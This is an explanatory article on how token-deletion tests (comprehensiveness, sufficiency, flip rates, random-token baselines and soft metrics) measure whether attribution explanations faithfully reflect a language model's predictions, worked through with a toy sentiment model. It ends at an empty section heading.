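# Controlling token-deletion tests of explanations for language models

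## What a token-deletion test measures

A token-deletion test checks explanations that mark a few tokens, or pieces of the input text, as important to a language model's output. The tester deletes those tokens, runs the model again on the rest, and measures how much the output changes. If the marked tokens were important, the change should be large. Researchers mostly use the test to compare explanation methods, and sometimes to argue that a particular explanation deserves trust.

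The pieces are tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes as units. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), explains why models do not simply use whole words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, and new words keep appearing in every language, so a fixed word list always has gaps. Smaller units can be combined to cover words the model has never met. A rare word can therefore span several tokens, and deleting only one of them leaves part of the word in the text. The worked examples below avoid this by treating each word as one token.

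### The number the test watches

A token-deletion test needs a number that can rise or fall. For a classifier, a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, that number is the probability the model gives to one label. The usual case is sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive and negative. Jurafsky and Martin introduce it with logistic regression. Each feature of the text has a weight, and the model adds up the weights and a constant to get a score z. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z into a probability between 0 and 1, and the label is positive if the probability is above 0.5.

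The running example is an invented model of this kind. "Superb" has weight +2, "thin" has weight −1, every other word has weight 0, and there is no constant. For the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", z is 1 and the probability of positive is 0.731. The example is useful because the right answer is easy to see from the weights. Only "superb" and "thin" matter, and "superb" matters twice as much as "thin".

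A generative model produces text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show how to use such a model as a classifier even though it has no list of labels. They give it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Dividing each probability by the sum of the two makes them add up to one.

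Companies that sell access to a model do not always reveal these probabilities. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) instead had ChatGPT write a confidence between 0 and 1 next to its label. This written confidence often did not change when they deleted a single word, which leaves a test of small deletions with little to measure.

Open-ended text has no label. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure how far the log-probability of the whole generated passage falls when the top-scoring parts of the input are deleted. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adds a variant for closed models. The test generates a new answer from the shortened input and uses a separate model to judge whether the new answer still supports the original.

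### Where the token scores come from

An attribution method scores each input token for its importance to one output. The tester removes the top-k tokens, which are the k tokens, or the k per cent of tokens, with the highest scores. The procedure is the same whatever produced the scores.

Attention weights take the least extra computation to obtain, because the model already produces them. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, they determine how much each token's representation draws on each of the other tokens. A transformer has many sets of these weights, one per "attention head", and their average is an unreliable guide to influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how much to rely on each head by deleting random parts of many inputs and fitting the heads' weights to the effects.

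Gradient methods calculate how steeply the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients, a common version, measures this relative to a baseline input such as an empty text. Each token has hundreds of such numbers, so researchers must combine hundreds of slopes into one score, and how they do this can decide the result. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, scored methods by how well their results agreed across translations of the same sentence. One gradient method got 0.06 when they averaged the slopes and 0.72 when they took the square root of the summed squares.

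Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the model's output changes. Occlusion removes one word at a time. LIME removes random subsets of words, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the difference a word makes over every order in which the words could be added. These methods need many runs of the model. Huang and colleagues used an average of 183 altered inputs per sentence for LIME, which took about 20 minutes, and SHAP is computationally demanding enough on long texts to limit large-scale use, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

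Testers can also ask a chat model which words were important to its answer. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score every word from −1 to 1. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked the model to list the words it needed to determine the sentiment, then blanked out those words and asked for the sentiment again in a fresh session. Self-reported scores are coarse. Huang and colleagues' sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used fewer than three different scores per sentence when it explained before answering, so the testers often had to break ties at random.

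These methods give different scores even on an easy case like the toy model. Gradients give 0.393 for "superb" and −0.197 for "thin", occlusion gives 0.462 and −0.150, and SHAP gives 0.421 and −0.190. The SHAP scores add up to 0.231, the difference between 0.731 for the full sentence and 0.5 for an empty one. All three sets of scores are defensible, and they put the words in the same order, which is the only thing a deletion test uses.

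### Faithful or merely convincing

Asking people whether they approve of the highlighted words measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to them. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this distinction, which most later work adopts, because an explanation can have either property without the other.

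Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. An explanation can also help people do better at a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with it, since a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should leave out human judgements of the explanation. They also exclude human-made reference labels, because explanations of wrong predictions need testing as much as explanations of right ones.

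An explanation can agree better with human judgment even though deleting the tokens it picks affects the model less. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. On the film reviews, attention agreed better with the human markings than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, out of a maximum of 1), but deleting LIME's tokens lowered the model's probability more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention.

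Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for a correlation between an explanation's agreement with human markings and its success in their deletion-style test. In three models, with about 400 examples each, they found none larger than 0.04 in either direction. Samples of that size would reliably detect a correlation of 0.14 or more, so only a weak link could still exist.

A token-deletion test measures faithfulness only if some parts of the input matter more than others and their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They list it as something the field relies on but decline to endorse it. The assumption fails for "not good", because deleting "not" changes what "good" contributes.

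### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score

ERASER also supplied the two measures that most studies still use. Let x be the text, r the set of top-k tokens, and j the target class, normally the label the model predicted for the whole text. Write p_j for the probability the model gives that class. Then:

comprehensiveness = p_j(x) − p_j(x without r)

sufficiency score = p_j(x) − p_j(r only)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the marked tokens are deleted, so a faithful explanation should score high. Sufficiency is the fall when only the marked tokens are kept, so a faithful explanation should score low. The name "sufficiency" causes confusion, partly because a *low* score is better and partly because "sufficient" has a stricter meaning in logic, whereas a low score means only that two probabilities on one text are close.

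For the toy sentence the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Text the model reads | z | p(positive) | Fall from 0.731 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 1 | 0.731 | – | positive |
| Without "superb" | −1 | 0.269 | 0.462 | negative |
| Without "thin" | 2 | 0.881 | −0.150 | positive |
| Without both | 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 | on the boundary |
| Only "superb" | 2 | 0.881 | −0.150 | positive |

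An explanation that names "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.462 and a sufficiency score of −0.150. The sufficiency score is negative because deleting the rest of the sentence made the model more confident, which makes sense since the rest contained "thin". An explanation that named "thin" would have negative comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the tokens really were the reason for the prediction.

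Comprehensiveness can depend on how the tester ranks tokens, even when the scores, the model and the sentence stay the same. Suppose k is 2. If the tester ranks tokens by signed score, "thin" comes last, the top two are "superb" and a neutral word, and comprehensiveness is 0.462. If the tester ranks by absolute score, the top two are "superb" and "thin", the pair deleted in the row without both words, and comprehensiveness drops to 0.231.

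### Several values of k, and flips

All of these numbers depend on k. DeYoung and colleagues first set k to the average length of the passages people had marked in each dataset, which makes a measure of faithfulness depend partly on human annotations. Their other approach was to compute comprehensiveness after deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and take the mean. They average sufficiency over the same percentages. The averaged score is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

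This works well on long documents, but the toy sentence has only nine words, so the five percentages come to 0.09, 0.45, 0.9, 1.8 and 4.5 words. If we round up, every step deletes "superb" and the mean of the five falls is 0.462. If we round down, the first three steps delete nothing and the mean is 0.185. (ERASER's printed formula also counts a step zero, which lowers both means.) Rounding also matters in real datasets, since the sentence pairs in one of ERASER's seven datasets average 16 tokens.

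Another version of AOPC deletes tokens one at a time, in order of score, until none remain, and averages over all the steps. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses this version to show that AOPC depends on the model as well as the explanation. It compares two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. In models this simple, each input's true importance is its weight, so an explanation that scores inputs by their weights is perfect for both. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which concentrates its weight on fewer inputs.

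The range of possible scores also varies among real models. On one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is excellent for the first and poor for the second. This makes comparisons of raw scores across models hard to rely on, yet Edin and colleagues count eleven studies at leading conferences that made them. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the tokens could reach for that model and text.

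The other common summary is the flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted label changes after the deletion. Testers like it because it needs no probabilities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it in place of ERASER's probability differences, counting how often the prediction changes after deleting the top-k tokens or keeping only those tokens. However, the flip rate doesn't measure how much the label's probability changes. A tiny drop can flip a label predicted at 0.51, while a label predicted at 0.99 can lose 0.40 without flipping.

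The two summaries can rank methods in opposite orders. When ChatGPT answered first and explained afterwards, Huang and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.27 for both LIME and the model's self-reported scores, and 0.20 for occlusion. Deleting the single top word flipped the prediction in 14 per cent of sentences for occlusion, 10 per cent for LIME and 7 per cent for the self-reported scores. With 100 sentences, those gaps are only a few texts, but Huang and colleagues point out that occlusion should do well on this test because it picks the word whose removal changes the prediction most, and the test then removes that word. In the toy model, the occlusion score of "superb" and its comprehensiveness are the same subtraction.

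LIME, SHAP and the learned attention method also compute their scores by deleting tokens, so a deletion test partly evaluates them on the same operation they use. This may partly explain why LIME did so well in ERASER.

### What a fall of 0.462 leaves open

Deleting "superb" lowers the toy model's output from 0.731 to 0.269 and flips its label. We can tell what this change means because we can see all the weights. The same change would be much harder to interpret in a model with billions of weights.

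A fall of 0.462 is large only in comparison with the falls from deleting other words. In the toy sentence, deleting any one of seven of the nine words would give a fall of exactly zero, but a real model may react to the loss of almost any word, so the fall has to be larger than what randomly chosen words would produce. The result can also depend on how the word is removed. Deleting the last word leaves an incomplete sentence, "The plot is thin but the acting is", and replacing it with a neutral word might give a different figure in a real model.

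The example is also a single text with a positive label that most readers would accept, so it doesn't show how the test behaves when the model's label is wrong. It has no margin of error either. An average over a few hundred texts and a handful of random draws needs one.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ERASER's two measures as a way to tell "necessary" evidence from "nearly sufficient" evidence. But a difference between two probabilities does not establish whether "superb" is necessary to the positive label, strongly influential, or just the word whose deletion lowered that label's probability most.

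## Comparing the chosen tokens with random tokens

Testers usually judge a fall in probability by comparing it with a random-token baseline. They delete as many random tokens from the same text as the explanation marked, record the fall, and repeat this with new random choices. If deleting the marked tokens lowers the probability no more than deleting random ones, the explanation is no better than a random choice of tokens by this measure.

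Deleting tokens removes evidence, but it also damages the text, making it out-of-distribution (unlike the text the model was trained on). The model's output may therefore shift whichever tokens are deleted. When the model's score falls after deleting the tokens an explanation marks as important, the fall combines both effects. Deleting random tokens does similar damage and usually removes less evidence, so the difference between the two falls is a better guide to what the marked tokens contributed.

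The toy model suffers no such damage because it only adds up weights, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Deleting one word from "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" lowers the probability by 0.035 on average over all nine words, and one of the nine deletions flips the label. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.462, about thirteen times the average for a random word.

In real models the random result can be far from zero. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* scores a set of input sentences by how well keeping only those sentences preserves the model's output, minus how well removing them preserves it. Randomly chosen sentences got negative scores. A method that scores zero therefore does better than chance here, so it would be too strict to treat zero as a sign of a useless explanation.

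The random baseline is useful outside deletion tests too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures whether an explanation in words makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. Naming the top-scoring sentence raised the exact-match score for those predictions by 16.9 points, but naming a random sentence raised it by 4.5, so about a quarter of the gain came from naming any sentence at all. When the explanations named single tokens, both the real and the random ones did poorly.

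### The ICE procedure

Basu and Chakraborty's ICE test compares the explanation's tokens with random sets of tokens. ICE keeps the explanation's tokens and removes all the others, so it is closer to ERASER's sufficiency score than to its comprehensiveness score.

The tester first runs the model on the full text and notes the score of the predicted label, s(x). A second run on an empty text gives s(∅). For a chat model, "empty" means the usual instruction with nothing where the text should be, which shows how far the model leans towards a label before it has read anything. The tester then keeps the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attribution scores, removes the rest, and runs the model again to get s(r). Normalised score retention, or NSR, is

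NSR = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

A value of 1 means the kept tokens support the label as well as the full text does, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. Values can fall outside that range. In the toy sentence, "superb" alone has an NSR of 1.65, because the model is more confident without "thin". "Thin" alone has an NSR of −1, and any other single word has 0.

Next, the tester draws 50 random sets of tokens from the same text, each as large as the explanation, and computes the NSR of every set. The win rate is the share of the 50 sets that the explanation beats. The effect size is the explanation's NSR minus the mean NSR of the random sets, divided by the standard deviation of the random sets' NSRs.

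The win rate ignores the size of each win, so it helps to have the effect size too. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, gradient scores for Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 97.2 per cent and an effect size of 2.50. Attention scores for the smaller Llama 3.2 had a lower win rate, 86.4 per cent, but a larger effect size, 3.77.

Every set drawn from one text has the same s(x) and s(∅), so normalising changes neither the win rate nor the effect size on that text unless the model gives the label a higher score for the empty text than for the full one. Otherwise, normalising matters only when someone averages NSR over many texts. When the empty text does score higher, the denominator is negative and the order of the sets reverses. For example, if the full text scores 0.60 and the empty text 0.70, a set that scores 0.65 has an NSR of 0.5, and a worse set that scores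 0.50 has an NSR of 2. A tester should look for such texts and compare the raw scores instead.

### What the random sets revealed

Basu and Chakraborty ran ICE on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets and two attribution methods, attention and gradients. They planned to use 500 texts in each of the 56 settings. With plain deletion, the explanation had a win rate below 50 per cent in 18 settings, 14 of which used gradient scores.

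For Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the gradient method gave its highest score to "a" in a sentence containing "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". The explanation beat none of the 50 random sets. The same thing happened with "tender, heartfelt drama" and "fast, funny, enjoyable". A reader who saw only the raw score for "a" could not tell that almost any other word would have done better.

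However, nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45 and 50 per cent, including 49.4 and 49.6, and are hard to tell apart from chance. The clearest failure was GPT-2's gradient scores on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 29.5 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty also tested a second way of removing tokens, which changed some verdicts.

ICE's verdicts were also compared with ERASER-style raw scores on a different kind of explanation, the sentences in a model's written reasoning. The comparison covered 120 settings, combining ten frontier models, six reasoning tasks and two measures. An explanation passed on raw score if its comprehensiveness was above 0.5, and passed under ICE if its win rate, the share of random selections it beat, was above 55 per cent. The verdicts differed in 53 settings (44 per cent), and in 49 of those the explanation passed only on raw score. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model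 answering commonsense questions, the selected sentences had a raw score of 0.95 but beat only 19 per cent of the random selections.

The raw scores in these disagreements were mostly between 0.65 and 0.99, and random deletions produced scores about as high. The size of the disagreement depends on the two cut-offs, both of which Basu and Chakraborty chose. A stricter cut-off for the raw score would have removed some of the disagreements, but not the Llama case, and no fixed cut-off can account for some models and tasks being much more fragile than others.

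### A ceiling on short texts

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate ICE with the text "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", where the explanation is "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full text scores 0.78, the explanation alone 0.72 and the empty text 0.50, so NSR is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. In this example the explanation beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 per cent.

There are only ten ways to choose two words out of five, and one of the ten is the explanation itself. If the 50 random sets are drawn independently, each has a one-in-ten chance of matching the explanation, and the formula does not count a tie as a win. Even the best possible pair therefore has an expected win rate of 90 per cent. It can still score 92 per cent or more if fewer than five of the random sets match it, which happens in about 43 per cent of runs.

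The ceiling is 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of possible sets of that size. If the explanation is 20 per cent of a five-word text, it is one word, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. For four tokens out of eighteen, there are 3,060 possible sets, so the ceiling hardly matters.

Ties also lower the win rate of an explanation that is no better than chance. Two words picked at random from the five would win 45 per cent of the time, and one word would win 40 per cent. A reader who expects 50 per cent from chance would call both worse than random. On datasets with many very short texts, ties could push a few settings just below 50 per cent.

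The tester can easily deal with ties by leaving the explanation's own set out of the random draws or by counting each tie as half a win. With half wins, a blind guess scores 50 per cent on average, and a perfect choice of two words out of five scores 95 per cent. For very short texts, it is simpler to test every possible set than to sample.

### What to match besides the number

ICE's random sets have the same number of tokens as the explanation and come from the same text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations made of single tokens with explanations made of longer spans, and adjusts k so that all remove the same number of tokens. Its random baseline, however, removes the average number across the dataset. If the explanations mark two tokens in one text and ten in another, the baseline would remove six random tokens from each, which is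 too many for the first text and too few for the second.

Tokens also differ in ways that affect how much damage a deletion does. Matching the random tokens to the chosen ones on another of these properties rules out one more reason why deleting the chosen tokens might have done more damage.

Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". Deleting the middle piece leaves "unable", which has a different meaning. If the explanation marks whole words but the random sets contain loose pieces, the random deletions can change words in this way, and the comparison is uneven. Drawing random whole words with the same number of pieces avoids this and shows whether the result depends on broken words. This matters most in languages whose words the model splits into many pieces. Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-2 uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English.

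The effect of deleting a token can depend on its position. Deleting the last word of a sentence leaves it unfinished, and deleting the first leaves an odd beginning. The gradient scores in ICE often favoured function words at the start of the sentence. Comparing the chosen tokens with random tokens from the same part of the text shows whether an explanation does better because of the words themselves or only because of their position.

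Five of the nine words in the toy sentence are function words ("the", "is" or "but"), and an explanation can beat most random choices by avoiding them. If we compare "superb" only with the other content words, "plot", "thin" and "acting", their average fall is −0.050. Comparing only content words is a harder test in a real model, where they usually matter more than articles, and it shows whether the method found the right content word.

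Explanations often mark a phrase, such as "falls completely flat". Deleting three neighbouring words makes one gap, while deleting three scattered words can make three. The scattered deletions may damage the text more, which makes the random baseline too strong and the explanation look worse than it is. Only eight of the 36 pairs of words in the toy sentence are neighbours, so randomly chosen words usually won't be adjacent unless the tester samples whole phrases.

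**Segment role.** A prompt may contain an instruction, a question and a passage, and deleting part of the question changes the task itself. The best evidence comes from *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether one language model can stand in for another. They deleted the segments of yes/no questions about a passage one at a time and checked whether the same deletions affected two models in the same way. The median agreement, measured as a squared correlation, was 0.451 over 55 pairs of models.

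To find out how much of the two models' agreement came from reading the text, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's results among segments and measured the agreement again. An unrestricted shuffle removed all the agreement. Shuffling only among segments with the same role, position, correct answer and answers from both models left 0.175, well over a third of the original figure. This agreement remained because deleting the question moved both models away from whatever they had answered, without either one responding to anything in the passage. When the researchers looked only at sentences from the passage, the same restricted shuffle reduced the agreement from 0.404 to 0.017.

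The effect was larger for another measurement, the distance that a deletion moved the model's internal representation of the text. Agreement between models on this distance was 0.843, and 0.681 remained after a shuffle among segments with the same role and position, mainly because deleting a piece of the system prompt (the standing instructions) moves every model's representation a long way. A deletion test of an explanation would give different figures, but the same problem can arise. If an explanation marks words in the question and the random sets come mostly from the passage, the explanation can score better than the random sets because of the role of its words. Drawing the random tokens from the same segment as the marked words fixes this.

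### When matching goes too far

Matching the comparison words too closely can hide a word's influence. If "wonderful" also has a weight of +2 in the sentence "The acting is superb and the script is wonderful", the probability of positive is 0.982, and deleting either adjective lowers it by 0.101. Deleting a random word from the nine lowers it by 0.022 on average, so "superb" clearly has more influence than a random word. But if the comparison word must also be strongly positive, only "wonderful" qualifies. The two falls are then equal, and "superb" seems to have no special influence, even though the model relies on both words.

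A reasonable rule is to match the random tokens to the chosen ones on properties that affect how badly a deletion damages the text, such as length, position and gaps, but not on properties that count as evidence for the label. Matching on the property that makes a word matter to the model is a mistake. Being a content word is a borderline property. Matching on it makes sense if the claim is that the method chose the right content word, but not if the claim is only that the chosen words matter more than most of the text.

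Matching on several properties at once also leaves few candidate tokens. "Superb" is the only content word in the last third of the toy sentence apart from "acting", so a comparison matched on both properties has one candidate. It is better to report the plain random baseline along with one or two matched ones, and to say how many candidates each match left. If an explanation beats the plain baseline but loses to the matched one, its tokens matter, but probably because of the property that the match held fixed.

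### Unequal removal in soft metrics

Choosing the top k tokens treats them all alike, even if some scored much higher than others. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use every token's score. They set to zero some of the numbers that represent each token inside the model. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about nine tenths of its numbers, and one with a score of 0.1 keeps about one tenth. The comprehensiveness version reverses these proportions.

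This design doesn't ensure that two explanations remove equal amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how much that can matter. In the variant they study, each token is either kept or removed whole, and the probability of keeping it equals its score, so the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so they keep half of any text on average. Gradient methods tend to give a few tokens high scores and the rest scores near zero, so they keep much less.

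On IMDb, a dataset of long film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, and four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. The random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, against 0.086 to 0.089 for the four methods. Higher is better in this version, but the random scores appeared better because they kept about four times as much of the review. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, got the best result, 0.138, and kept 62 tokens.

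Huang and Chan's remedy, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS (for comprehensiveness and sufficiency), fixes the expected share of tokens at a chosen value π. It raises every score to the same power, α, chosen so that the average score equals π. Take four tokens with scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The scores add up to 1, so the test keeps one token on average. With α = 0.5 (the square root), the scores become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the test keeps 1.6 tokens on average. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average over 15 random maskings each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

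The gradient methods did better once the amounts were equal. Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and all eight beat random scores on sufficiency, on average over five datasets. But on comprehensiveness, three of the eight had a lower average than random scores with one model, and two did with the other. On the short sentences of SST-2, random scores ranked first out of nine with one model and second with the other.

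The averages also don't show where the methods have an advantage over random scores. With Llama on SST-2, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency when the test kept between 50 and 65 per cent of the text. On comprehensiveness, some methods beat them once π reached 0.6. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods may put the top few tokens in the wrong order, but they cannot say which. Either way, the result weakens the case for explanations that highlight a handful of words, since the methods did not reliably beat chance when the test kept only a few.

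Ordinary deletion gave similar results. Huang and Chan also deleted tokens in order of score, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded how often the label flipped. With Llama, every method beat random order on average over three datasets, but on IMDb integrated gradients and plain gradients scored 0.169 and 0.168, below random order's 0.177.

### How many tokens to remove

The random baseline changes with k, because a larger random set is more likely to include an important word by chance. Suppose the explanation of the toy sentence ranks words by signed score, so that its top k are "superb" and then neutral words. The table shows the effect of k by comparing these words with every possible set of the same size. A tie does not count as a win.

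| Words deleted | Explanation's fall | Mean fall, random sets | Random sets that flip the label | Explanation's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.035 | 11% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.067 | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.462 | 0.097 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.151 | 28% | 72% |

No set of words can do better than the explanation at any of these sizes. Its win rate still drops from 89 to 72 per cent as k grows, because a larger share of the random sets also contain "superb" and not "thin", and these tie with it. Win rates at different values of k are therefore not comparable, even for the same text and explanation.

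In real models, changing k can raise or lower the win rate and can reverse a conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty varied k from 10 to 50 per cent on German and French texts. For GPT-2 on the German texts, attention's win rate was 47.2 per cent at the smallest k and 66.6 at the largest, while the rate for gradient scores fell from 54.5 to 42.0. A tester who kept 10 per cent of the tokens would conclude that gradients beat chance and attention doesn't, and one who kept 50 per cent would conclude the opposite. Basu and Chakraborty chose 20 per cent as a middle ground, where attention was at 52.7 and gradients were at 46.2.

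So k should depend on the claim being tested. If an interface highlights three words, the test should use three words. If the claim is about a whole ranking, the test should compare the explanation with the random baseline at several values of k, since an average over k can hide a crossing like the one in German. In both cases the tester should fix k before looking at the results, because reporting the best of several values gives the explanation extra chances that the random sets didn't get.

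### Stronger comparisons than random words

Most words in a long text have little effect on the label, so it can be easy to do better than random words. Three other comparisons can be more informative.

One test is to delete the tokens with the lowest scores. If the ranking is right, this should lower the probability less than a random deletion does. In the toy sentence with signed scores, the lowest-ranked word is "thin". Deleting it gives a drop of −0.150, meaning the probability rises, compared with a drop of 0.035 for a random word and 0.462 for "superb". This tests both ends of the ranking. It is fairly easy to pass, though, because a method that puts every article and comma at the bottom will usually pass even if it ranks the content words wrongly.

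Another comparison is with a word list, or any simple rule that doesn't use the model. For sentiment, that could be a published list of positive and negative words. If deleting the listed words lowers the probability as much as deleting the explanation's words, the attribution method has added nothing beyond the list. Chlenski and colleagues used such a rule when they tested how often an open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, could identify the passage sentence whose deletion affected GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, it was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance. Picking the sentence that shared the most content words with the question was right 63 per cent of the time. Word matching alone achieved more than half of Qwen's gain over chance.

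The last option is to look for the best possible set. For single words this takes one run of the model per word, and the result is the same as occlusion. The tester can then report the explanation's exact rank, for instance first of nine. For sets of four tokens from a sentence of eighteen, testing all 3,060 combinations is still feasible on a small model. For 20 tokens out of 100 there are about 5 × 10^20 combinations, so the tester has to use a search that adds one token at a time and may miss the best set. Even an explanation that beats 95 per cent of random sets can achieve only half of the largest possible fall, because random sets rarely come near the best one.

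### Testing the metric itself

When an explanation fails to beat random tokens, the explanation or the metric may be at fault. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) evaluates metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Estimating it requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, and nobody has those for a real model. Chan, Kong and Liang therefore paired explanations from established methods (LIME, word omission, gradients and integrated gradients) with random scores, assuming that the established methods are very likely to be more faithful. They drew 8,000 pairs for each dataset and model, and counted how often each metric ranked the established method's explanation higher.

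| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency score | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as tokens return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 193 |
| Correlation of scores with single-token deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 193 |
| Share of tokens needed to flip the label | 67.6% | 64.0% | 79 |
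| Flip after deleting the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

BERT is an early transformer, and the CNN is an older, smaller type of network. The percentages are averages over three datasets. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do best on average and need few runs.

The 8.1 per cent in the last row is far below the 50 per cent a coin toss would get, mostly because of ties. Deleting one token rarely flips the label, so the metric usually gives the real explanation and the random one the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure to rank the real one higher. The figure therefore shows that the metric seldom separates two explanations, not that it ranks bad ones above good ones.

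Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to argue for their soft metrics. Soft comprehensiveness scored 0.529 on average, against 0.394 for a normalised form of the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency scored 0.462 against 0.349. Ties probably explain part of the low scores here too, because the normalised metrics score every rise in probability as zero. Huang and Chan's finding also casts doubt on these results, because if the random scores had a different average from the real ones, the two explanations in each pair removed different amounts, and the comparison partly measured that difference.

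A deeper problem is that the argument is circular, because diagnosticity assumes that established methods beat random scores, which is what the random-token baseline is meant to test. In ICE, gradient scores had a win rate below 50 per cent in 14 of 28 settings. If those scores were no better than chance, a metric that ranked them above random scores would be wrong but would score higher on diagnosticity. If they were good and ICE was wrong, the low win rates would be evidence against ICE. Neither test alone can show which is the case.

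We can avoid this problem by using models for which the correct explanation is known. Chan and colleagues suggest linear regression for future work, and the toy model is a small example of that. When we rank its words by their true signed weights and compute ERASER's averaged comprehensiveness with the percentages rounded up, this ranking beats a random one in 17 of 18 cases and ties in the other, which gives a diagnosticity of 94 per cent. However, the toy model has no interactions between words and does not react to broken sentences, the two things that cause trouble in practice.

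In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit facts in full-sized language models so that they know which explanation is faithful. They edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so the explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful to the other. Zaman and Srivastava then check whether a metric scores the right explanation higher for each copy.

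Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics for explanations written in sentences, on four tasks and two models. None of the metrics scored significantly above chance (0.5) in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable one checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased. Its scores ran from 0.509 to 0.609, and five of the eight were significantly above 0.5. Metrics that record a change in probability did far better than those that only record whether the answer changed. On the fact-checking task, the score of a metric that replaces the reasoning with filler rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when it recorded the change in probability instead. This looks like the problem with ties again, and it is a reason to measure falls in probability rather than changes in the answer when comparing an explanation with random tokens.

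None of the seven metrics is a token-deletion test, so these scores are not direct evidence about comprehensiveness. But the same approach would work for it. A tester could train a model to rely on one planted word, so that the faithful explanation is known in advance, and then measure how often the deletion test ranks that word above randomly chosen ones.

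## How the method of removal changes the result

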